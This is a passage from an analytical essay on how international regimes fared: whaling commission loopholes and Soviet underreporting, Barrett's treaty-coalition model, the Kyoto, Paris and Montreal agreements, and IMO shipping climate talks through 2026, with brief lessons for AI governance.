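In its early years the commission set a single limit for the large Antarctic whales, measured in "blue whale units". One blue whale counted as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because each yielded about the same amount of oil. The limit of 16,000 units did not cap each species separately, so whalers could go on killing blue whales after they had become rare, as long as there were enough fin whales to pay for the voyage. The convention also forbade the commission to divide the limit among countries, so fleets raced each other for it.

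By the mid-1950s the commission's scientists were warning that stocks were declining. *Too Much Is Never Enough*, by Ivashchenko and Clapham, reports that seven countries objected to a cut in the catch limit to 14,500 units. Norway and the Netherlands then left for a few years during a quarrel over national shares of the catch. Members reduced the limit to 4,500 units only in the mid-1960s, when far fewer whales were left.

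Instead of filing objections, the Soviet Union secretly ignored the catch limits, even while arguing for lower ones in the 1950s. Its fleets killed an estimated 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. In the Antarctic they killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported only 2,710. A secret report from 1961 estimated that 60 percent of the Soviet Antarctic catch broke the rules, and that the fleets would have to stop taking these whales if foreign observers came aboard.

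Norway had proposed such observers in 1954, but the Soviet Union, often with Japanese help, delayed them until 1972. Large-scale Soviet cheating then stopped, although some false reporting continued. Japanese reports also changed. In *What's the catch?* (2015), Ivashchenko and Clapham compared Japanese records for the North Pacific with the Soviet fleet's internal ones. In 1968 and 1969, Japanese fleets reported that 97 percent of the female sperm whales they killed were of legal length, while the Soviet records put the figure for Soviet fleets at only 7 percent. The gap narrowed sharply once observers were on board. This is some of the best evidence from any of these regimes that inspection changes conduct.

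### The moratorium of 1982

Any state could join the commission, whether or not it hunted whales, and by 1982 the opponents of whaling had enough votes to set catch limits. That year, members voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. They also promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits.

Norway objected in time, so the moratorium has never bound it. Norway stopped commercial whaling after 1987 and resumed it in 1993. The Soviet Union also objected but ended its hunt in 1987.

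Iceland did not object to the moratorium. It hunted under scientific permits until 1989 and left the commission in 1992. When it returned in 2002, it attached a reservation to the moratorium, which had the effect of an objection made twenty years late. Several members disputed the reservation, but Iceland has relied on it for commercial quotas since 2006, according to the American animal welfare group AWI (2018).

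Japan also objected, and its fleets took 5,519 whales under its objection, according to the commission's *Total catches*. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* recounts that Japan withdrew the objection after the United States threatened to end its access to American fishing grounds. The threat worked only once, because American boats took over those grounds within a few years. In 1987–88, the first season after its Antarctic hunt under objection ended, Japan began killing minke whales there under scientific permits.

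### The court case over research whaling

In 2005 Japan began its second Antarctic research program, JARPA II, under which it planned to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that the program was not for purposes of scientific research.

According to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges applied a narrow test of whether the program's design and conduct were reasonable given its stated aims. They declined to define scientific research and did not ask what Japanese officials really wanted. They held that killing whales for research could be reasonable, as could selling the meat to help pay for it.

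Japan lost because it could not justify the number of whales it set out to kill. The minke target was about double that of the previous program, although the two programs had much the same aims. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to answer its questions. Japan had not studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on methods such as biopsies. Its fleet had also fallen far short of the targets, taking only 103 minke whales in 2012–13, yet Japan maintained that the results were still useful. This suggested to the judges that the targets were higher than the research required. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers after killing about 3,600 minke whales.

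The court found, by 12 votes to 4, that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had therefore violated the moratorium. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits. It did not forbid new programs and said only that it expected Japan to take account of its reasoning.

The judgment constrained Japan mostly during the next season, when Japan obeyed the order and killed no whales in the Antarctic. In 2015 it started another program there, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year, 61 percent below the old target but more than three times the catch of 2012–13. Japan also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life, so no other country could easily bring the same case again.

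### Managing whaling or ending it

Japan's main grievance was that the commission had changed its purpose. Under the convention's preamble, conserving whales was meant to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Article V requires amendments to rest on scientific findings and consider the interests of the industry and its customers. In the early 1990s the commission's scientists produced a cautious formula for safe catches, a type of harvest control rule. Members accepted it in 1994 but never used it, because they could not agree on how to inspect a renewed hunt.

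Opponents of whaling reply that the same convention calls for conservation and lets members set any limit, including zero. They can also point to decades of false reports to justify refusing any hunt without strong inspection. In his dissent, Hisashi Owada, the Japanese judge at the court, described one side as holding that the convention's meaning evolves with attitudes to whales, and the other as holding that its legal basis is the same as in 1946. The majority said it was not the court's job to settle differences over whaling policy.

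Japan has the stronger argument about what the drafters intended. But members were not obliged to keep sharing the drafters' aims, and by the 1980s most did not.

Neither side had the three-quarters majority needed to change the Schedule. In 2006 supporters of whaling won a 33 to 32 vote declaring the moratorium "no longer necessary", Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* reported, but the declaration had no legal effect. A compromise proposed in 2010 would have given Japan, Norway and Iceland agreed quotas for ten years, but members could not agree on it.

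At the 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan proposed a committee on sustainable whaling and an easier way to amend the Schedule. Members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27. They voted 40 to 27 for a declaration that reaffirmed the moratorium and made the recovery of whales to pre-industrial numbers part of the commission's role. Japan announced its withdrawal that December.

### Japan's catch before and after it left

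Japan left the International Whaling Commission on June 30, 2019, and resumed commercial whaling the next month, only in its own waters, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan. It ended its Antarctic hunt because it could no longer issue permits under Article VIII. The hunt had also been expensive and politically damaging.

| Period | Legal basis | Whales | Of these, in the Antarctic |
|---|---|---|---|
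| 1986 and the 1986–87 Antarctic season | Objection | 2,769 | 1,941 |
| 1988 and the 1988–89 season | Scientific permits | 241 | 241 |
| 2005 and the 2005–06 season | Scientific permits | 1,243 | 866 |
| Last programs before withdrawal | Scientific permits | 637 (planned per year) | 333 |
| 2025 | Outside the commission | about 290 | 0 |

The 2025 figure comes from ORCA's *Japan’s 2025 whaling season*. World Animal News' *Japan’s 2026 Whaling Season Underway As 412 Whales Face Slaughter* reports that Japan allowed a catch of 412 whales for 2026, including 58 fin whales. Japan says it still uses the commission's scientific formula, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs estimates that the annual limit for each species is less than 1 percent of the stock. If those estimates are roughly right, the current hunt is a small threat to the stocks, and the case against it rests mainly on animal welfare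 and distrust of whalers' reports.

Norway's recent quotas have been at least 1,000 minke whales, but its boats have caught about half that or less since 2023. Norway also stopped requiring automatic monitoring devices on whaling boats in 2023, according to EIA, a British campaign group. Iceland's only fin-whaling company killed 24 fin whales in 2023 and none in the next two years. The campaign group Pro Wildlife still counted three whaling countries in August 2026 (Kämmerer, *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*, 2026).

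The commission met in Hobart, Australia, in September and October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda had drafted a resolution that could have led to renewed commercial whaling, but its supporters withdrew it on the last day, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). Antigua and Barbuda also tried to block the 2026 budget and failed, OceanCare's *IWC70* reports. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed too, as it had at several earlier meetings. In 2022, opponents prevented a vote on the sanctuary by walking out, which left the meeting without a quorum, according to Simmonds's *International Whaling Commission* (2024).

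Whether the commission is a hollowed-out regime depends on what one considers its main function. It no longer manages any commercial hunt, but it maintains the moratorium, supports research and sets quotas for Indigenous hunters. Members extended those quotas in 2024 for six years.

### Did the exits empty the rule?

EIA (2024) calculates that Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, nearly all of them by routes that the convention left open. On this reading, the moratorium mainly bound countries that did not want to hunt. Scientific permits weakened the moratorium most, because they let Japan expand its catch from a few hundred whales to more than a thousand while remaining a member in good standing.

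On the other reading, the exits kept whaling states in the commission while whaling shrank. The 44,000 whales killed come to roughly 1,150 a year. In the 1960s whalers killed nearly 70,000 a year, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024). Some stocks have also recovered. The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026) reported that about 50,000 humpbacks were migrating to the Antarctic in 2026. Japan's Institute of Cetacean Research finds that North Pacific fin whales have increased since 1976.

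The moratorium was only partly responsible for the fall in catches and the recovery of whales. Catches had fallen a long way before 1982 because there were fewer whales and less demand for their oil. The commission had protected southern humpbacks since 1963 and North Pacific fin whales since 1976. Those older bans and, for the humpbacks, the end of Soviet cheating contributed at least as much to their recovery as the moratorium did. Norway was never bound by the moratorium, yet its annual minke whale catch fell from about 2,000 before the moratorium to about a quarter of that in recent years. Other countries' catches would probably have fallen somewhat without the moratorium too.

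Iceland is the best evidence that legal exits, such as objections and reservations, keep states in the commission. It left when it had no valid objection and rejoined once it could attach a reservation. Japan's history fits this reading less well, because membership gave Japan the legal basis for its Antarctic hunt, and the hunt stopped when Japan left.

In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when others, especially a powerful member, had already left. Nationalism at home was not the main factor. The finding on earlier departures is a worry for the WHO after the American withdrawal. Japan's departure from the whaling commission fits the finding on preferences well, but no wave of departures followed.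 The commission had 89 members in 2018, including Japan, and 89 again in 2026.

Whale stocks collapsed early on because of the problem's structure, which the ban on national quotas made worse, and because of an enforcement failure, which observers later reduced. The conflict since 1982 is mainly a legitimacy failure, because the whaling states do not accept the commission's right to ban the hunting of plentiful whales. Those states would probably not have accepted the convention without its legal exits, even though the exits look like a design failure.

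Whaling rarely comes up in the AI debate. It is most relevant to proposals that would ban a kind of AI development but exempt research, because a government that issues its own permits can decide what counts as research.

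## Climate agreements compared with the ozone treaty

Norway, Iceland and Japan escaped the whaling ban by objecting, attaching a reservation or leaving. Avoiding cuts to greenhouse gas emissions is easier, because a government can stay out of a climate treaty and still benefit from the cuts that members make, which economists call free-riding. Governments have the same incentive to free-ride on protection of the ozone layer, but members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol have phased out about 98 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, while greenhouse gas emissions remain near record levels.

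### Barrett's model of who joins

The economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would join an environmental treaty that nobody can force on them, first in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and then with simpler mathematics in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). In the simplest version, each country either abates one unit of pollution or does nothing. Abating costs that country c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of b. Because c is larger than b, no country abates alone. If k countries form a coalition and abate,

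each member's payoff = (k × b) − c

each outsider's payoff = k × b

Members decide together, so they abate only if k × b is at least c. The size of the stable coalition is therefore the smallest whole number k that is at least c/b.

Suppose that each country's abatement gives every country a benefit (b) of 1 and costs the abating country (c) 3.5. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they would not abate. Four members would each get 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop abating and it would get nothing, so it stays. A fifth country would get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 by staying outside. The coalition therefore has four members, regardless of whether the world has ten countries or two hundred.

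The next table applies the formula to a world of 100 countries, with b still equal to 1.

| Cost of abating (c) | Stable coalition | Total gain if all 100 abate | Total gain with the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 9,650 | 386 |
| 50.5 | 51 | 4,950 | about 2,525 |
| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In the model, coalitions are small when the potential gains from cooperation are large. If abatement is cheap compared with its benefits, a few countries gain enough from one another's cuts to continue without the rest, so a country can leave a large coalition without causing it to collapse. If abatement costs almost as much as it is worth to the whole world, the coalition would collapse if any member left. That gives members a reason to stay, but they gain little from cooperating.

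The result does not depend on cheating, because Barrett assumes that all members keep their promises and the coalition is still no larger. Chayes and Chayes disagreed with Downs and colleagues only about why members do so. The threat to abandon an agreement for good can hold two states to a bargain, but it becomes hard to believe when there are many. In the first row of the table, if one of 100 cooperating countries cheated, each of the other 99 would have to give up a payoff of 95.5 to punish it, so they would do better to overlook the offense.

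According to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, real environmental agreements have 25 members on average, many more than models of such agreements usually predict. This may be because members promise little, or because the models oversimplify by treating countries as identical. Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that the consensus that coalitions will be small rests on examples with particular formulas.

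In Harstad's model, more countries join a treaty if it limits emissions but leaves investment in clean technology to each country. If an expected member stays out, the others sign only a short agreement and wait for it to return. Short agreements discourage investment, because a country with a lot of clean technology will have to accept deeper cuts in the next round. A country therefore loses something by staying out, which makes free-riding less attractive.

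### The Kyoto Protocol

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change set a general aim of avoiding dangerous warming, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol added binding targets. For the first period, 2008 to 2012, 35 industrialized or former communist countries promised to cut emissions by an average of 5 percent from 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets, on the grounds that rich countries had caused most of the problem.

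This division kept the United States, the treaty's most important potential member, from joining. In July 1997 the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign a climate agreement that set no targets for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed anyway but never asked the Senate to approve the treaty, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was that a country had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. But countries had to negotiate their targets for the next period, so a government facing the penalty could ask for an easier target or refuse to accept one. Making the penalty legally binding also required an amendment, which the parties never adopted.

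Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17 percent above it. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would leave, and its environment minister said that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the other parties could have found Canada in breach. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained members but took no targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set the targets for that period entered into force on its last day, December 31, 2020.

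All the countries that remained bound by their first-period Kyoto targets met them, although some had to buy permits or credits from abroad. Russia and Ukraine met theirs without effort because their industries had collapsed after 1990.

Statistical estimates of Kyoto's effect face the same selection problem as studies of the IMF's Article VIII. To get around it, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict ratification, assuming that membership had no direct effect on emissions. They found that Kyoto targets reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not change its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making its imports. Some of the pollution seems to have moved abroad. Their method is open to doubt because governments that join international courts may also be greener for other reasons.

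Other researchers have used synthetic controls. They combine countries without targets into a composite whose emissions matched those of the treaty country before the treaty, then compare the two afterward. Maamoun (2019) used a version of this method and also found a reduction of about 7 percent, but Almer and Winkler (2017) found very little effect in the major emitters they studied. A modest cut in the countries with targets is plausible, but the effect on global emissions was smaller and may have been close to zero.

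### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped negotiated national targets. Its members aim to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C, but each chooses its own pledge. Members must submit a new pledge every five years, report on their progress and take part in a collective review. They have no legal duty to achieve their pledges, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish them. In Barrett's terms, nearly every country could join because membership required so little of them.

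Even the duty to submit a pledge has proved hard to enforce. Only about two-thirds of countries had submitted pledges for the latest round when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its 2026 Emissions Gap Report, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The table shows how UNEP's projections of warming by 2100 have changed.

| Year of projection | Under current policies | If countries carry out their pledges |
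|---|---|---|
| 2015 | just below 4°C | 3 to 3.5°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6 to 2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The current-policy figure for 2015 comes from IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap but Gap Remains Large* (2025), and those for 2026 come from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Small changes between years mean little. For example, according to the abstract of the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), new methods accounted for 0.1 degrees of the improvement in 2025, and the American withdrawal was expected to cancel another 0.1 degrees.

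Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement, by 0.8 percent a year since 2016 compared with 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015. They reached 58.4 billion tons in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tons, but 124 others added 7.2 billion. If countries carry out their current pledges, emissions in 2035 will be 11 to 15 percent below the 2025 level. Keeping warming below 2°C would require a cut of about 24 percent, and the lowest path still available for returning to 1.5°C would require 45 percent.

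Projected warming under current policies has fallen by about one degree since 2015. UNEP calls the Paris Agreement's role in lowering the projections "pivotal", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025), but that is a judgment, not a causal estimate. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and solar panels were already getting much cheaper before 2015 because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. The agreement may have helped by giving governments a reason to adopt long-term targets and investors a reason to expect stricter policies.

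The timing is evidence against giving the climate treaty most of the credit for the earlier improvement in projected warming. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a research group that assesses national policies, finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years and that the latest pledges did not meaningfully improve the outlook. If the cycle of pledges and reviews were the main cause of the earlier improvement, the latest round should have helped more. Nobody has reliably separated the treaty's effect from other causes. A few tenths of a degree is a reasonable guess for how much it has lowered projected warming, and one degree is too high.

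### Consensus, American withdrawal and the Antalya summit

Members of the climate convention meet every year at a conference of the parties, or COP. They have never adopted their rules of procedure. The draft prepared for the first COP in 1995 contained competing versions of a voting rule, one of which would have let a two-thirds majority decide when all efforts at consensus had failed. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting. Ever since, the parties have applied the draft rules except the one on voting, and have made substantive decisions by consensus.

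Consensus means that nobody formally objects, and the president of the meeting has some freedom to decide whether anybody has objected. At the 2010 summit in Cancún, the meeting's Mexican president declared a decision adopted over Bolivia's protest. A president could hardly override a large emitter or a major bloc in the same way. In 2011 Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed allowing a vote as a last resort, but that change would itself have needed broad agreement, and the parties did not adopt it.

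The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later and left again in January 2026. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledge and long-term target adds 0.06 to 0.07 degrees to projected warming. It assumes the United States would have kept its promises, so the estimate probably overstates the direct effect of leaving. The estimate also excludes any effect on other governments.

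The summit in Antalya, Turkey, opened on November 9, 2026 and ran almost two days over. On November 22 its president, Murat Kurum, announced that parties had objected to the overall decision, the "Antalya pact", and that it was not adopted (quoted in Xinhua, *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal*, 2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change had rejected the text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance.

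Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, and rely partly on unnamed sources. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, which blocs containing more than 100 developing countries did not support. Many of those countries were willing to accept the pact despite their complaints about finance. The two accounts agree that the states asking for stronger action blocked the text. Those states evidently preferred no agreement to a weak one.

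A voting rule might not have helped them. If Chatterjee and Kung counted correctly, a two-thirds vote could have passed the weak text but not the one the EU wanted. Voting can keep a small minority from blocking deep cuts, but only if a majority supports those cuts.

The failure left existing obligations unchanged. The parties still adopted decisions on adaptation, finance and help for workers who lose jobs in the energy transition, and about 80 countries signed a separate pledge to get 35 percent of their final energy from electricity by 2035. But the parties also failed to agree on how to improve their decision-making, and put that item on next year's agenda.

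### Why the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A few companies in rich countries made most of them, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. By the late 1980s these companies expected to have substitutes they could sell instead.

The benefits of a ban were also far larger than the costs. An American government study from the time estimated that the treaty's controls would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the country would gain roughly $1.4 trillion even if it adopted them alone, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. A country whose own benefit from acting (b) exceeds its cost (c) in this way should act whatever others do. Barrett holds that every industrial country would have wanted to ban these substances unilaterally.

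On this view, the treaty had to solve two remaining problems. Poorer countries had less reason to give up CFCs, and production could move to countries outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol dealt with both:

- Members may not trade in the controlled substances with non-members, and they also restricted imports of products containing them. A country that stayed out would lose both supplies and customers.
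- Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and since 1991 a fund paid for by richer members has covered their added costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the others had agreed to set up the fund.
- Members can tighten the limits on listed substances by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, with no objection procedure. The original treaty would only have halved CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

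In practice, members of the ozone treaty have always tightened its limits by consensus, but the treaty allows a vote, and a government that knows it can lose one has more reason to compromise.

The ozone treaty has no inspectors and relies on governments to report their own figures. In 2018 American atmospheric scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although members reported almost no production. Scientists later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and investigators from the campaign group EIA found foam makers there who admitted using the gas. The Chinese government then cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had largely fallen back. The violation went unnoticed for several years, but no government could have hidden it permanently, because CFC-11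 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades.

### Design or an easier problem?

Much of the 98 percent came from rich countries that had strong reasons of their own to act. The treaty probably made them act sooner, since several European governments had resisted deep cuts before 1987. Its design mattered more in developing countries, where CFC use was growing quickly and governments might otherwise have waited decades to act.

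The ozone treaty's design would have been much harder to use in Kyoto. Barrett notes that delegates had suggested the treaty as a model, but that Kyoto contained nothing to deter free-riding. The ban on trade in CFCs and refrigerators affected a small part of the economy. Nearly every traded product requires fossil fuel, so a similar ban would have hurt members about as badly as outsiders, and few would have believed the threat. The EU now has a narrower measure that charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, and developing countries complained about it in Antalya. Paying for other countries' energy systems would also cost far more than the few billion dollars the ozone fund has spent.

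The Kigali Amendment of 2016 applies the ozone treaty's design to a climate problem. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Most countries have agreed to cut them by 80 percent or more over the coming decades, with trade restrictions and payments from the ozone treaty's fund. Emissions of fluorinated gases, which include HFCs, were still rising in 2025, so it is too early to call the amendment a success. Still, the number of states that accepted binding limits suggests that a strong agreement on a climate problem is possible, although limits are easier to accept for a few industrial gases with known substitutes than for fossil fuels.

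The climate regime has struggled mainly because of the structure of the problem: cutting emissions is costly for each country, and most of the benefit goes to others. Enforcement of the Kyoto Protocol also failed, and the regime's lack of a voting rule is a design failure, but fixing either would probably have led some large emitters to stay out or leave.

In the AI debate, people cite the ozone treaty as evidence that states can restrict a dangerous technology, and the climate talks as evidence that they can't. The ozone treaty is the better precedent only if the leading AI states would gain from restraint even if others did not join.

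## The International Maritime Organization and the influence of shipping interests

The Kyoto Protocol set no limits on emissions from international shipping, which produces nearly 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. It left their regulation to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for ships. The IMO took until 2018 to adopt a climate strategy, and ships still pay no global price for their emissions. Critics blame shipping companies, whose employees sit on some national delegations. But in the 1970s the same agency required expensive equipment on oil tankers over the objections of most shipping states.

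### How tonnage gives small countries weight

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it. This flag state applies its laws on board and must enforce IMO rules. Open registries accept foreign-owned ships for a fee and often offer low taxes and light regulation. In January 2025, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had 46.5 percent of the world's shipping capacity on their registers, according to UN figures in Marina Civil's *UNCTAD*. Most of the owners are based in other countries, such as Greece, China and Japan.

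Each IMO member has one vote, but a large registry also gives a country influence in other ways. Dues depend mainly on the size of a country's registered fleet. Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues* reports that Liberia paid £5.5 million of the IMO's £37.5 million budget for 2025. Psaraftis and Kontovas's *Influence and transparency at the IMO* reports that Panama contributed £20.5 million from 2014 to 2017, while the United States contributed £1 million.

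Tonnage also affects when rules take effect. A new IMO treaty usually needs ratification by a minimum number of states with a minimum share of the world's fleet, because a treaty that the big registries ignored would cover few ships. A 2009 treaty on the safe scrapping of ships did not meet its conditions for taking effect until 2023, when Bangladesh and Liberia joined.

Amendments used to be slow as well, because two-thirds of the parties had to accept each one explicitly. Changes to the oil pollution rules that governments agreed on in 1969 took effect only in 1978. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, now uses tacit acceptance for its technical annexes, which treats silence as consent:

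1. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt the amendment.
2. Governments then have at least ten months to object.
3. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors have half of the world's tonnage between them.
4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not opted out.

A single state gains less from opting out than Norway did under the whaling convention, because other countries can apply MARPOL's rules to any ship that enters their ports. But states that together register half the world's tonnage can block an amendment by objecting to it. The three largest registries are only a few percentage points short of that share, so with one or two others they could probably stop an amendment that nearly every other country wanted.

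### Company employees on national delegations

Transparency International (2018), an anti-corruption group, assessed the IMO on nine indicators of transparency, accountability and integrity. It read IMO documents, consulted more than 20 interested parties and sent the agency a questionnaire. At a July 2017 meeting of the environment committee, eight of the 12 delegates from the Marshall Islands worked for International Registries, the American company that runs the country's ship registry. Brazil brought five advisers from the mining company Vale. Such delegates can determine their government's position, and they do not have to declare conflicts of interest. Trade associations also attend as observers, and they outnumbered civil society groups 312 to 64 at the latest meetings of the IMO's five committees.

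Outsiders could not easily check what any of these people did. IMO reports did not normally record individual delegates' positions, and journalists could not name speakers in open sessions without their consent. Observer groups risked expulsion if they criticized the agency. When Australia and other members proposed reforms later that year, a group including the United States, Britain, Japan, Panama and the Marshall Islands opposed even discussing wider access to information or the role of industry bodies.

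The research group InfluenceMap found business representatives on 31 of 100 national delegations at an IMO meeting in July 2017. One of its researchers said shipping companies had "completely captured policymaking bodies at the IMO", according to DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry* (2017). The IMO's secretary-general disputed the report.

These counts show that companies had unusual access, but not that they controlled decisions. Psaraftis and Kontovas examined the April 2018 meeting that adopted the climate strategy. Shipowners' associations sent 47 people, and more shipowners' representatives came with national delegations. Four of Greece's ten delegates were from the Union of Greek Shipowners. But the Clean Shipping Coalition, which represents environmental groups, brought 29 people, some of them from InfluenceMap. Greece, whose owners control the world's largest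 fleet, had a small delegation and submitted few proposals.

Psaraftis and Kontovas also criticize InfluenceMap's scoring, which marked organizations down for opposing stricter efficiency rules even if their doubts were technical. They found no evidence that the industry had coordinated to delay climate rules. They concede that intent is nearly impossible to prove, and they call their findings conjectures because they rest partly on personal experience of the meetings. They worry more about classification societies, private firms that inspect ships and certify that they meet the rules. One such firm, DNV GL, had ten people at the meeting, across three delegations.

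### Why climate rules took until 2018

Transparency International's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change* linked the long delay after 1997 to the influence of private companies. The IMO's members adopted energy-efficiency standards for new ships in 2011 and agreed on a roadmap in 2016. In 2018 they adopted a strategy to cut shipping's emissions by at least half by 2050, but it set no price on emissions or fuel standard.

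Most of the obstacles on record came from governments. China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia fiercely resisted the 2011 standards, which passed only because members took a rare vote. In 2013 the committee suspended talks on a carbon price, mainly because developing countries argued that such a price conflicted with the principle that rich countries should do more. After the 2018 strategy, members replaced a plan for the "prioritization" of measures with one for their "consideration". Psaraftis and Kontovas think members made this change to keep countries such as the United States and Saudi Arabia on board.

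Industry may still have contributed. InfluenceMap accused the three main shipowners' associations of lobbying against binding targets, and governments that opposed such targets had little reason to resist the lobbying. Companies and several large states both opposed them, so the influence of each is hard to measure.

The Marshall Islands offer some evidence against the theory that registry employees control a delegation. In 2021, the country joined the Solomon Islands in proposing a levy of $100 on each ton of ships' emissions, one of the toughest proposals before the IMO. A private company ran its registry and had supplied most of its delegates a few years earlier, but the government, whose islands are barely above sea level, evidently had its own policy.

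### The Net-Zero Framework

In 2023 IMO members raised their goal to net-zero emissions by about 2050. In April 2025 they approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would gradually reduce the greenhouse gases that large ships may emit per unit of energy, with an easier and a stricter target for each year. Ships that missed a target would need "remedial units", which would cost $380 per ton for emissions above the easier target and $100 per ton for emissions between the two targets.

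In 2028 the targets would be 4 and 17 percent below the 2008 average. For every 100 tons it emitted, a ship still at that average would need four of the expensive units and 13 of the cheap ones, which would cost $2,820, or about $28 per ton. The charge would rise as the targets tightened. The money would go into a fund that rewarded ships for using very clean fuels and helped developing countries.

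After approval, the text still needed formal adoption, which members were due to consider in October 2025. In the meantime, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the fee. On October 17, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, and Saudi Arabia then asked for a vote on adjourning for a year. The IMO's lawyers ruled that the adjournment motion came first, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*. Lloyd's List reported that the adjournment passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight countries absent. China and Russia voted for it.

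The order of votes probably made less difference than it seems. Adoption needed two-thirds of those voting, so if the 106 votes had split the same way on adoption, supporters would have fallen 22 short. This is only a rough guide, because some countries that voted for delay did not oppose the framework itself. The United States had also sought to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, which could have delayed an adopted text for years.

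Members did not hold the postponed vote in 2026 either. On December 4, the environment committee ended a week of talks by agreeing on an outline for a new text instead of reconvening the special session. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes.

| | Framework approved in April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
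|---|---|---|
| Fuel targets | Two tiers from the start | One target that later splits into two, with levels and dates still open |
| A ship that misses its target | Buys remedial units | May instead invest in projects to cut shipping emissions, possibly at a profit |
| Money for developing countries | Paid from the fund | Probably less, since weaker targets and direct investment would bring the fund less money |
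| Entry into force | 2027 | 2029 at the earliest |
| First year of compliance | 2028 | 2030 |

The investment option is the most serious weakening. If shipowners can choose their own projects and keep the returns, missing a target might cost them little, and the poorest islands would probably attract few of the projects. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the committee may also make the early cuts smaller and the later ones larger. That would postpone most of the cost, and future governments could weaken the later targets before they took effect.

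Talks will resume in April 2027 on the new text, which could replace the earlier framework. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write guidelines and check compliance later. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that Tuvalu's transport minister said his country might take the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

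### Did the industry or governments stop the carbon price?

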